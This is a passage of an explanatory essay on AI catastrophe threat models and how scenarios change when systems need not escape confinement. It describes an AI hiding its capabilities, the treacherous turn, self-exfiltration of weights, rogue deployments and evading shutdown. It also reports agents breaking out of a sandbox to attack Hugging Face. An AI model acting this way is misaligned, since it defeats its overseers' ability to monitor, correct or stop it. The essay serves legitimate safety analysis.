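# How catastrophic AI scenarios change when a system no longer has to escape

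## Threat models and the escape step in early AI scenarios

In writing on AI safety, an AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence kills people on a vast scale or leaves humanity permanently unable to steer its own future. Researchers began describing how one might happen long before anyone had built a system that could cause it. In many early accounts, the builders keep the dangerous system on an isolated computer, and it has to escape before it can do great harm. Writers call this confinement boxing, which means that the system can affect the world only through narrow, guarded channels.

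Many of today's systems are not confined in that way. Customers let them browse the web and read email, some run on hardware their developer has never seen, and developers' own staff use others with few restrictions. A scenario that depends on a breakout describes such systems poorly. That might mean the danger is larger than the early writers thought, or only that one detail of their scenarios is out of date.

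### What a threat model is

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what could stop each step. The idea comes from computer security. A bank's security staff might note that a thief could steal an employee's password, log in from outside and order a transfer. They would also note that requiring a second code, sent to the employee's phone, would stop the thief at the login.

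A pathway is a complete sequence of steps that ends in the harm, and a required step is one without which the pathway fails. For the password thief, logging in from outside the bank is a required step. If the bank blocks outside logins, that pathway fails, although a bribed clerk could still order the transfer from inside the building. If the bank opens its systems to logins from anyone, the thief has one less step to complete, and the staff lose a chance to catch him.

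AI researchers use threat models to decide what to look for in a system. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) took eight properties from published threat models, including strategic deception, self-preservation and persuasion, and graded the quality of the evidence for each in 19 recent studies. They rated loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability. The property closest to the older idea of escape is autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running without help. They rated it "speculative" because the only two studies they had on it had conflicting results. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grades are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

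Those eight properties all belong to the system itself. Uuk and colleagues mention another line of work, by Stix and colleagues, that looks instead at a system's permissions, the means of action available to it and the setting in which people use it. The escape step depends on both, because whether a system needs to break out depends on what people have already allowed it to do, and its abilities determine how hard that would be.

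### Weights, harness and sandbox

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful output, but nobody can yet tell from the finished weights what the model will do in a new situation. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

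On its own, a model only turns input into output, usually text into text. To make it act, engineers wrap it in a harness, software that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and carries out its actions. If the model's output contains a command to open a web page, the harness opens the page and includes the contents in the next call. The industry calls a model running in such a loop an agent.

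The agent's code usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment typically separate from the servers that hold the weights. Sandboxes are older than AI agents. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), technology firms have kept sandboxes isolated for a generation so that malware samples or unfinished mobile apps inside them could not do damage outside. The article was prompted by incidents in which models from at least three firms reached the open internet from such test environments and breached real victims.

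Laboratories and security firms are now discussing whether to connect some of these sandboxes to the internet on purpose. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, a company that runs such evaluations, argues that a test of what a model can do should come as close as possible to the real threat. TNW (2026) notes that Irregular has a stake in the question, since its own misconfigured environments had let models reach the internet. A model that gets out through a misconfiguration has shown less skill than one that breaks through a working barrier, though the victims outside may not notice the difference. In both cases the agent has acted outside the sandbox, but its weights may well not have moved.

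### Misalignment and misuse

Threat models for AI differ in who or what directs the harm. Uuk and colleagues call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. Misalignment alone does not mean that anyone has lost control, since, as they point out, sufficient safety measures might still contain a misaligned system.

In misuse, a person directs the harm, and the system may do exactly what that person wants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, lists the risk that a misaligned AI overpowers humanity separately from the risk that whichever humans control a superintelligence take over. A superintelligence is an AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

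A misaligned system in a box has to find its own way out, but a person who misuses a system is already outside and can act on its output. A box with a text channel does not stop a user from asking for a plan of attack and following it. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. For example, someone could strip the safeguards from a model for a criminal purpose and then find that it pursues aims that neither they nor the developer intended. The early escape scenarios, however, are about misalignment, and in them the system itself escapes.

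### Bostrom's takeover sequence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He supposes that a superintelligent system with no equals wants to take control of the world, leaves aside its motives for the moment, and describes four phases of a takeover.

1. In the pre-criticality phase, scientists build a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own intelligence. At first the human programmers do most of the work.
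2. In the phase of recursive self-improvement, the system becomes better at AI design than its programmers. Each improvement now helps to produce the next, and its abilities climb very fast.
3. In the covert preparation phase, the system works out a long-term plan. It hides how capable it has become and acts the part of a docile assistant, while it gathers what the plan requires.
4. In the overt implementation phase, it is strong enough to drop the secrecy. It might begin by killing humanity with a weapon that it had developed and spread unnoticed, or it might simply start building on such a scale that people lose the habitat they live in.

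The escape comes in the third phase of Bostrom's scenario. If the builders have confined the system to an isolated computer, it can manipulate its human gatekeepers into connecting it to the internet, or hack its way out through flaws in the box's security. Social manipulation and hacking are two of the six "superpowers" Bostrom lists, along with strategy, technology research, making money and improving the system's own intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary for an online reading group, explains that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

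Once the system is online, it can spread to more hardware, learn more, and earn or steal money. It can then act in the physical world by taking over automated laboratories, recruiting human helpers or buying services. The first two phases can take place entirely inside the box, but nearly everything after the escape requires access to the outside world. A confined system therefore has to escape to get the hardware, money and physical help that the rest of the plan needs.

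Bostrom also discusses at length a way out that requires neither hacking nor persuasion. The builders might watch the system in a sandbox and release it once it has behaved well for long enough. An unfriendly system that understood this would behave well until its release and show its real aims only when nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The system doesn't need to break out, because its builders release it after a test that can't distinguish a friendly system from an unfriendly one that is waiting to be released.

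Escape was already conditional in 2014. Bostrom has the system escape if someone has confined it, perhaps for safety reasons, and Grace's summary has the AI escape from human control "if need be". Bostrom also retells a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of AI catastrophe, in which the system has internet access from the start and doesn't need to escape. It works out how to design proteins that will assemble into simple molecular machines, emails the matching DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and gets someone, by payment or deception, to mix the vials that arrive by post. The crude machines that result build better ones. Bostrom notes that without internet access, the system would need extra steps, such as talking or hacking its way out. The pathway therefore already existed both with and without an escape, and the version without one is now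 the one that fits the systems people build.

Some critics reject the sequence at an earlier point. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence among humans to a human among mice, and Davis asked whether an elephant among mice might be a better comparison. If he is right, a system could get out of its box, or start outside it, and still fall well short of the fourth phase. His objection applies equally with or without a box, so it is a reason to doubt the whole scenario but does not help in judging what the escape step contributes.

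### Why the early writers pictured a box

Confinement seemed a natural starting point because of three things that these writers took to be likely.

Early AI scenarios involved a single dangerous system. Bostrom thought that if the takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence took only days or weeks, two projects would be very unlikely to go through it at the same time. He looked at six technologies that the great powers raced to develop in the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, and found that the leader was between about one and sixty months ahead of the next country. Even the shortest of those leads would outlast a very fast takeoff. If there is only one dangerous system, there is only one computer to isolate, and it makes sense to ask whether its containment will hold.

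The early scenarios also included builders who would take precautions. Bostrom discussed extensive measures, such as keeping robotic arms out of the box, surrounding it with metal mesh in case the system learned to send radio signals through its own circuitry, and limiting communication to a slow text-only link, or perhaps to yes-or-no answers. He had limited trust in these measures and wanted them only as a supplement to giving the system the right aims, but he expected a serious project to consider them. He also acknowledged that confinement makes a system less useful, and that a completely isolated system would be of no use to anyone.

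Finally, they pictured a project that worked in secret. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project that seemed close to success, with the Manhattan Project as one of his models, and he did not rule out a small team or even a lone programmer. An ordinary software company could serve as a front. Such a project has no customers asking it to connect the system to their email, so the drawbacks of confinement, which Bostrom recognised, fall on people who may be willing to accept them.

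The AI industry now sells access to its models, so for these companies that cost is lost revenue. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that people were still debating whether to box an advanced AI some fifteen years ago. They say the idea now seems "rather quaint" because laboratories make every effort to connect their systems to the internet and let them run code. The two have argued for years that AI is likely to kill everyone, which gives them a reason to portray the industry as reckless, but web access and the ability to run code are indeed selling points for AI products.

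### Systems that start outside the box

The assumption that an AI system is confined no longer holds in three situations. First, developers and their customers give models internet access for ordinary work. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that a system with this access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer. Second, some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. Third, staff and automated agents inside AI companies run models with wide permissions, often before public release.

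Each of these cases partly or wholly lacks a step that Bostrom's sequence requires. How much this matters depends on which systems boxing would have stopped. It might have stopped many that were too weak to hack or talk their way out but strong enough to do great damage once online. Those systems now have more pathways to catastrophe, so catalogues of the routes by which an AI could gain a decisive advantage, such as the researcher Kaj Sotala's, need to be reviewed. Yudkowsky and others argued early on that no box would hold a superintelligence. If they are right and only a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, removing the escape step takes away an obstacle that would not have held, and those catalogues stay much the same.

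## Four things that the word "escape" covers

In Bostrom's sequence, once the system is online, it can act on the outside world and copy itself to other machines. Its builders can no longer watch it, and they probably can't switch it off. For a program on a single isolated computer, these four changes would happen more or less together, so the word "escape" was enough to cover them all.

People now use "escape" for events that have little in common. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a pre-release OpenAI model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. OpenAI then paused the model, so the company could evidently still stop it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how outsiders might detect a loss of control from public information, describes an agent that escapes its developer's control through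 self-exfiltration, theft or scheming. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to a computer that its developer does not control. In a theft, people take the weights, and the model may do nothing. A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while working towards others, and it might never leave the developer's servers.

The same paper allows for hybrid cases, such as an authorised system that starts to acquire outside resources without permission. It's hard to say whether that system has escaped, but one can still ask what it can do, who holds its weights, whether anyone is watching it and whether anyone could stop it. Some of the answers may well suggest that it has escaped and others that it hasn't.

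### The four conditions

Outside reach is the ability to act on systems and people beyond the developer. It usually comes from internet access, but a chatbot without that access can still influence its users, just as Bostrom's boxed system could talk to its gatekeepers. An agent that can only download web pages has less reach than one that can send email and spend money.

Custody of the weights concerns who holds copies of them, since each holder can run, change or delete their own copy. The developer has sole custody until a copy ends up elsewhere, such as with a thief, with the public, or on a server the model has rented. A stolen copy does nothing until someone runs it, so a change of custody can have large effects that come only later.

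Freedom from oversight means a system runs without the monitoring and limits the developer applies to authorised use. These might include a second model that reads the agent's output, a rule that a person must approve certain actions, or filters that block requests for help with weapons. Only the developer's own measures count here. Someone who downloads a model can monitor it closely, but the developer will not see what it does.

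Durability against shutdown is the ability to keep running after the developer or the authorities try to stop the system, and it depends on how hard they try. A company might overlook a small hidden process in its routine checks but find it quickly once engineers go looking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme form called "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown, until a population of copies outlives the original's task. The paper places this in open environments where agents from many organisations interact and no one has the authority to shut all of them down. The organisation that deployed the first agent may believe it has retired the copies, although their actions still trace back to it. Copying alone would not make a system this durable, since a hundred copies in one rented data centre would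 all stop if the owner cut the power.

### Leike's test of control

Jan Leike proposed a test of control in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, which he wrote while working at OpenAI. A developer controls a model if and only if it can shut the model off, limit who can use it, move it to other machines and delete it. As a rule of thumb for the near future, Leike suggested asking whether the model is running on the developer's own servers. If it is running on someone else's, the developer can ask the owners for help, but they may refuse or not answer.

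Passing this test does not make a model safe. Leike expected that models under their developers' control might still cause harm by accident, through misuse or deliberately. But developers can still stop such a model once they notice the harm, which limits further damage. He therefore thought the key question about misalignment was whether a model could exfiltrate itself. He also thought a developer could probably never regain control of a model that had done so, because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to find.

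He added that self-exfiltration mattered mostly for proprietary models, since open-source ones "are already exfiltrated with their release". A developer that publishes weights can delete its own copy but not anyone else's, so it fails the test from the first download. This happens without any breakout, and the developer may be happy with the result.

Of the four conditions, Leike's test mainly covers custody and durability. Restricting access is related to oversight, but a developer that can restrict access passes even if it has no idea that it should. The test does not cover outside reach, although a model can talk to millions of people a day while running on its developer's servers.

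*The Missing Boundary* (2026) defines loss of control by what an agent does. In the paper's notation, $s_t$ is the state of the environment at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action that the agent carries out, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$ is the set of actions that the operator has authorised in that state. The change in the environment that an observer could detect afterwards is $\Delta(s_t, a_t)$. The operator has lost control if, at some time $t$,

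$$a_t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(s_t, a_t) \neq \emptyset,$$

and no safeguard interrupts the change. Considering a forbidden action doesn't count, and neither does an attempt that a safeguard blocks. The advantage of this definition is that investigators can check it against files and logs and don't have to rely on the model's account of its own intentions.

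The two definitions can disagree in either direction. Suppose an agent deletes a database that it had no permission to touch. Its operator has lost control as *The Missing Boundary* defines it, but the developer passes Leike's test because it can delete the model a minute later. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer fails Leike's test even though the model has taken no action. A headline saying that a company has "lost control" of its AI could mean either situation, and the company would need to respond quite differently to each.

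### Two definitions of a rogue deployment

The term "rogue deployment" is meant to be more precise than "escape", and it has at least two definitions. Buck Shlegeris introduced his in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, from Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. He starts from a model powerful enough to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe without safety measures, so its developer applies them to every use of the model, including use by its own staff. A rogue deployment is one in which these measures are absent.

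Shlegeris uses the term "rogue deployment" to divide catastrophes into two groups. In one, the safety measures stay in place throughout but don't reveal what is happening until it is too late. In the other, something goes wrong that allows a rogue deployment to start, and that deployment then causes the catastrophe. He uses "catastrophe" only for the final harm, such as an AI or another adversary amassing power or starting a war, and explicitly excludes an AI's escape from its data centre. An escape is then an intermediate event, and only one of the ways a rogue deployment can start.

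Rogue deployments can be external or internal. In an external one, the weights leave the data centre and run on hardware that the developer does not control, where someone can retrain the model to remove its safety training. In an internal one, the model runs without its safeguards on the developer's own machines. Several kinds of culprit could be responsible:

- The model itself could start an unmonitored copy while it works as an agent on AI development.
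- An employee could do it for personal gain or for an extremist cause, and senior managers might do it to win a power struggle. Someone might also just skip the safety steps out of laziness.
- Hackers who had broken in but could not get the weights out could run the model where it is and operate it from outside, which would give them most of the benefits of a stolen copy.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses a different definition. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed starting such a deployment separately from making it robust, and concluded that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust. In the terms used here, a system can be free from oversight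 and still have little durability.

The definitions differ over an employee who secretly runs a model with the monitoring switched off. Shlegeris counts this as a rogue deployment because the safety measures are absent. Under METR's wording it probably isn't one, since a human knows about it and is directing it, though one could argue that an employee acting against company rules can't give the relevant permission. The definitions also differ over an agent that starts ten helper agents without telling anyone, while the developer's monitor reads everything the helpers do. METR's wording covers the helpers, but Shlegeris's doesn't because the safeguards still apply to them.

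METR was assessing the risk from misaligned agents, so it makes sense to ask whether any person knew or agreed. For misuse, Shlegeris's version works better, because the danger from a model without safeguards doesn't depend much on who removed them.

### Leaving a sandbox without the weights

Most AI agents run on several machines at once, so breaking out of a sandbox usually does not move the whole AI somewhere else. Shlegeris describes the usual arrangement in Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*. One server holds the weights, another runs the harness, and a third runs the agent's code in a sandbox. He expects even fairly careless developers to keep these separate, because that is already standard practice.

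Shlegeris gives the example of a personal agent that uses Anthropic's model Claude and runs commands on his laptop. The agent's code is on the laptop, but the weights are in Anthropic's data centre. To copy them, the agent would have to hack into Anthropic, and Shlegeris points out that it would have no advantage over any other outside hacker.

An agent that gets out of a sandbox inside the company may start closer to the weights, since the servers that store them could be on a connected network. It would still have to break into one of those servers, read the files, get a very large amount of data past any upload limits, and find a machine elsewhere to receive it. Some research requires direct access to the weights, so developers sometimes put a copy on the machine where the agent runs its code. The agent would then only have to transfer the weights to a machine elsewhere.

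In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got from a sandbox onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later deactivated, encrypted and restricted the pre-release model involved (OpenAI, 2026). Although the agents had reached outside systems, OpenAI could still do what Leike's test requires with the copies it knew about. Passing the test can't rule out a copy that the developer hasn't found, so someone also has to check what left the servers.

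An attack of this kind is a loss of control in the sense of *The Missing Boundary*, because unauthorised actions had effects on real systems. It fits METR's idea of a rogue deployment less well, since people had started the agents and knew they were running, even if they didn't know what the agents were doing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists breaking out of sandboxes as an example of "overreach", in which an agent knowingly goes beyond what its user intended. Under Shlegeris's definition, the answer depends on which safeguards survive the breakout. The sandbox was one safeguard and it failed, but an agent whose every step still passes through the developer's monitoring isn't running without safeguards.

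### Agents that go on using the developer's servers

An agent could leave its weights behind and keep using them. It could copy its harness and notes to a rented server and from there send requests to the developer's model as any customer would, using stolen login details or an account it pays for. The harness is tiny compared with the weights, so a limit on large uploads wouldn't stop the agent from leaving.

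This agent has outside reach, and the developer still has sole custody of the weights. The other two conditions hold only in part. The developer can read the requests that arrive at its servers, but any limits it built into the original harness, such as requiring a person's approval for certain actions, are gone. The developer can also close the agent's account if it can identify which one it is. If it can't, it could take the whole model offline, but that would cut off every paying customer. The agent might respond by opening another account or by switching to another company's model, which would change the weights it uses but not its notes or its plan.

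By Leike's rule of thumb, the developer is in control here because the model is running on its servers. The developer does control the weights, but the rule is a poor guide to whether anyone can stop this agent. METR's definition fits the case well, provided that no human set the agent up or knows about it. Shlegeris's definition fits less well because the protections that the developer applies to all customers are still in place, though they may not be catching anything.

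An unmonitored copy inside the developer's own data centre is nearly the opposite case. An agent doing AI research on a machine with access to the weights might start a second copy of the model there, without the usual monitoring. Both definitions of a rogue deployment apply. The copy is free from oversight, but it can reach outside systems only as far as the network allows, and the weights have not left the data centre. Even so, the developer's custody of the weights is less secure than it appears, because the agent can now run the model for its own purposes, as a thief could.

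Leike's rule of thumb again gives control to the developer, and it is again partly right. Shlegeris notes that the company knows where its data centre is and can shut down the whole site, or even destroy it, if necessary. That would be expensive, but having the option makes an internal rogue deployment easier to end than an external one. However, Leike's argument assumes that the developer stops a model after noticing a problem, and the developer may take a long time to notice this copy because nobody is watching it.

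### A downloaded model and a persuasive chatbot

A criminal who downloads a published model is a different case, because the developer released the weights on purpose. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) points to Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to use. He argues that a free and open model can't have guardrails, and that nothing can stop someone from using it for cyberattacks. That is slightly too strong, because a developer can train a model to refuse some requests before publishing it, and police can arrest people who use it for crime. But the developer can't make the refusals last once other people can alter the weights. *Beyond Release* (2025) gives similar reasons for keeping parts of an AI system closed, namely that a developer can't monitor a downloaded model and is less able to intervene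 or withdraw access.

The criminal's copy seems to fit the wording of Shlegeris's definition of a rogue deployment, because it runs without the developer's safeguards. But the definition assumes that the developer tries to protect every use of its model, and a developer can't do that once it has published the weights. METR's definition does not apply, since a human knows about the model and wants it to run. There is also no loss of control in the sense of *The Missing Boundary* if the criminal is the operator and the model does as he asks, though the harm might still be severe.

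A harmless use can look the same to the developer as a criminal one. After the July attack, according to The Record, Hugging Face's security team wanted to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 logged attack events. The models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained attack code and commands, so the team switched to an open-weight model that it ran itself. Like the criminal, these defenders were running a model beyond its developer's oversight, but it would be odd to call that rogue. The absence of the developer's safeguards is weak evidence of how dangerous a particular use is unless one also knows what the model can do and who is running it.

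In the last hard case, all the safeguards are in place. Shlegeris imagines a model that many people use as a companion and that slowly manipulates public opinion. Each conversation seems acceptable, and the bias is too slight for anyone who reads a sample of them to spot. The model has outside reach through its users, but it meets none of the other three conditions because the developer holds the weights, monitors the conversations and can switch the model off at any time. It passes Leike's test and is not a rogue deployment under either definition. If the operator has authorised it to chat, it may never take an action that is recognisably unauthorised.

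Shlegeris thinks that a model that isn't vastly cleverer than people would have to take a very large number of actions to cause a catastrophe of this kind, which would give the developer many chances to notice. That seems a good reason to think it is harder to cause than a catastrophe that begins with a rogue deployment. It is not a reason to leave it out, particularly when the companies concerned already have the users.

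### What each situation supplies

An escape in Bostrom's sense would give a system all four conditions, but internet access gives it only outside reach. A developer that connects its model to the web still holds the only copies and can still monitor them and turn them off. An agent might use the connection to obtain the other three, for instance by hacking the servers that store the weights, but each of these further steps can fail.

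Publishing a model's weights gives custody of the model, and freedom from the developer's oversight, to whoever downloads it. Publication alone doesn't give a misaligned model any power over the person running it, who can monitor it or delete the copy. That person can also connect it to the internet without asking anyone. The file is durable because nobody can recall it once enough people have it, but each running copy still needs hardware and electricity, which somebody can usually cut off.

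One agent inside an AI company may have direct access to the weights and little monitoring, while another at the same company can only send requests to a closely watched server. Wide permissions can bring a system close to meeting several conditions without fully meeting any of them. The table describes each situation before a system or a person takes any further step.

| Situation | Outside reach | Custody of the weights | Freedom from oversight | Durability against shutdown |
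|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer gives a model internet access | Yes | No: the developer holds all the copies | No: the developer can still monitor and limit the model | No: the developer can take the model down |
| A developer publishes the weights | Not automatically, but anyone with a copy can add it | Yes, for anyone who downloads them | Yes, for copies outside the developer's servers | Yes for the published file; not necessarily for any one running copy |
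| Staff and internal agents use a model with wide permissions | Depends on network access | No transfer, but some staff and agents may be able to read or run the weights | Partly, where monitoring is weak or people can bypass it | No: the company controls the machines, though it has to notice the problem |

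## How removing a required step changes a risk estimate

Bostrom's system has to get out of its box before it can cause a catastrophe, but a system that starts with internet access does not. How much this difference raises the risk estimate depends on whether a system's ability to escape is related to how dangerous it is. If the two are unrelated, someone who gave the escape a one in twenty chance would multiply their estimate by twenty. The two are probably closely related, in which case the increase can be much smaller.

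### A pathway as a chain of probabilities

A pathway leads to catastrophe only if every required step happens, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Each of these has to be a conditional probability, meaning the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. For three steps $A$, $B$ and $C$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B),$$

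where the vertical bar stands for "given".

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith used a chain like this to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on such risks. His six premises concern systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research.

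| Premise, given that the earlier ones are true | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power against their makers' intentions are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
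| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In a note from May 2022, Carlsmith put his overall estimate above 10%. He asked readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers, and admitted that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Now take a pathway that includes an escape. Let $p$ be the probability that the system escapes, and $r$ the probability that the rest of the pathway follows if it does. The risk is $p \times r$. If the system no longer has to escape and nothing else changes, the risk becomes $r$, which is larger by a factor of $1/p$. An escape probability of 0.05 makes the risk 20 times as large, and one of 0.5 makes it twice as large. At 0.99 the factor is about 1.01, so the estimate barely changes for anyone who was already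 nearly certain that the system would escape.

This rule applies only to estimates that include an escape step, and Carlsmith's doesn't. The systems in his chain reach the outside world because people deploy them. He mentions unintentional deployment, which would presumably include an escape, as an exception that his premises leave out. Someone who accepts his 5% might raise the probability of the fourth premise a little on learning that companies connect their models to the internet, if they had expected more careful deployment. But that isn't a reason to multiply the total by 20, because the estimate has no escape factor to remove.

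### Why the other probabilities change as well

Even in a chain that does contain an escape, removing that step usually changes the other terms. Breaking out of a well-guarded system is difficult, so the systems that manage it tend to be the more capable ones, which are also the most likely to cause a catastrophe afterwards. Leike argued that tighter security makes self-exfiltration harder, but that the models that still manage to copy themselves out will be more capable and will do more harm.

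An illustration shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 10% of systems are strong. A strong system escapes with probability 0.9 and, once out, causes a catastrophe with probability 0.5. The other 90% are weak. A weak system escapes with probability 0.05 and then causes a catastrophe with probability 0.01. (These are not estimates of any real system.) For a system picked at random, the risk when it has to escape is

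$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.045.$$

If no system has to escape, the risk is

$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.059.$$

The risk has gone up by a factor of about 1.3. The average escape probability is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.135$, so the simple rule would have given a factor of $1/0.135$, or about 7.4.

The simple rule removes the 0.135 probability of escape and keeps the probability of about 34% that an escaped system causes a catastrophe. It fails here because the 34% is conditional on escape, and two thirds of the systems that escape are strong. When escape is no longer required, the estimate has to cover all systems, most of which are weak, and the correct figure is 5.9%.

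The result is very different if weak systems are more dangerous. If a weak system causes a catastrophe with probability 0.2 once it is outside, and everything else stays the same, the risk is 0.054 when systems have to escape and 0.23 when they don't, which is about 4.3 times as high. The table shows results for other values.

| Chance that a weak system causes a catastrophe once outside | Risk if systems must escape | Risk if they need not | Increase |
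|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 1.1 times |
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 1.3 times |
| 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.095 | 2.0 times |
| 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.230 | 4.3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.500 | 7.4 times |

In the bottom row, the weak systems are as dangerous as the strong ones, and the simple rule is exactly right. Further up the table, more of the danger comes from systems that would have escaped anyway. So the increase depends mostly on whether systems too weak to escape can still cause a catastrophe.

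The same calculation works for any number of classes. If class $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of all systems, escapes with probability $e_i$ and causes a catastrophe once outside with probability $c_i$, then

$$\text{increase} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i}{\sum_i w_i\, e_i\, c_i}.$$

This is still one divided by an escape probability, but that probability is now an average weighted toward the systems that would do the most damage outside. In the first example, the weighted average is 0.77, not 0.135. When people disagree about how likely an AI is to escape, it helps to ask which AI they mean, because the relevant probability is the one for systems capable of catastrophe.

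Removing the escape step can also change which systems defenders need to worry about. When weak systems have a 0.2 chance of causing a catastrophe, they account for about a sixth of the risk if they have to escape and more than three quarters if they don't. If no escape is needed, a developer that directs all its precautions at its strongest model would miss most of the risk.

### What counts as a weak system

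"Weak" here means too weak to get out of a box, but such a system could still be very good at something dangerous. Sotala argues in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that writers have concentrated too much on superintelligence. He thinks they should ask whether a system has the "crucial capabilities" for doing great damage, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare, even if it is unremarkable in other ways.

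Two of these examples, hacking and manipulating people, overlap with the skills Bostrom's system uses to get out of its box. A system good enough at either to cause a catastrophe might well be able to escape, so removing the escape step would add little to the risk estimate. But a system could know how to make a dangerous pathogen and be bad at breaking into computers, and the box might have been a real obstacle for that system.

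How much capability a system needs to cause a catastrophe depends on the defences it meets. Sotala points out that the danger from a given level of skill in biological warfare depends on how well the world can defend against biological attack. He also notes that ordinary human intelligence is enough to do enormous damage from the right position, since whoever has authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. A weak system could therefore be dangerous in some settings, and the probability of 0.01 or 0.2 in the example would depend on what people had connected the system to.

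The effect of removing a step also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Carlsmith's chain ends with the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. Sotala also considers events that kill ten million people or more, which a system could cause without being able to take over the world. Carlsmith gives only a 40% chance that power-seeking which has already done a trillion dollars of damage would grow into complete disempowerment. So removing the same step could raise the risk of a takeover only slightly but raise the risk of a disaster with ten million deaths a great deal.

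### When only part of the step disappears

Internet access can make an escape easier without making it unnecessary. It supplies only outside reach, one of the four conditions that come with a full escape, so a pathway that also requires the other three still requires the escape. If the connection raises the probability of escape from $p$ to $p'$, the simple rule multiplies the risk by $p'/p$ instead of $1/p$. An increase from 0.05 to 0.4 would make the risk 8 times as large, while removing the step completely would make it 20 times as large.

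The missing conditions matter more for weak systems than for strong ones. In the example, a strong system can go on to escape fully with a probability of at least 0.9, so it loses little by starting with internet access alone. A weak system will probably remain where its developer can watch it and switch it off, which makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe than it would be after a full escape, perhaps much less likely. The size of the increase depends mainly on weak systems, so a developer can limit it by keeping good control over its connected models.

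That argument doesn't cover misuse of a published model, over which the developer has no such control. Estimates for misuse therefore need their own numbers rather than a factor taken from the misalignment case.

### Sotala's other ways out

The calculations above also leave out the possibility that an AI could gain freedom of action without escaping. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two kinds of model. In a conjunctive model, such as Carlsmith's chain, several conditions must all hold for the disaster to happen, so the disaster can't be more likely than any one of them. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. The entry's example is Nate Soares's view that there are many separate ways for advanced AI to end in catastrophe.

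Real disasters usually mix the two, for instance when either $A$ and $B$ together or $C$ alone is enough. Engineers draw such combinations as fault trees. According to *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Barrett and Baum suggested using fault trees for AI, to combine the ways a system can fail with the ways the protections around it can fail.

Kaj Sotala applied this reasoning to confinement in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016). Critics had argued that AI catastrophe required an implausibly long series of events, including the AI's escape from confinement. Sotala replied that the AI needs the ability to act on its own, and that escape is one of three ways it could gain that ability.

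The AI might escape by manipulating people or finding a security flaw. Sotala thinks that a carefully designed AI might stay confined if it has some motivation of its own to do so and several outside safeguards monitor it. But one cautious group's success doesn't solve the problem if another group later releases its own AI.

People might also release the AI on purpose. Sotala gives four reasons why they would:

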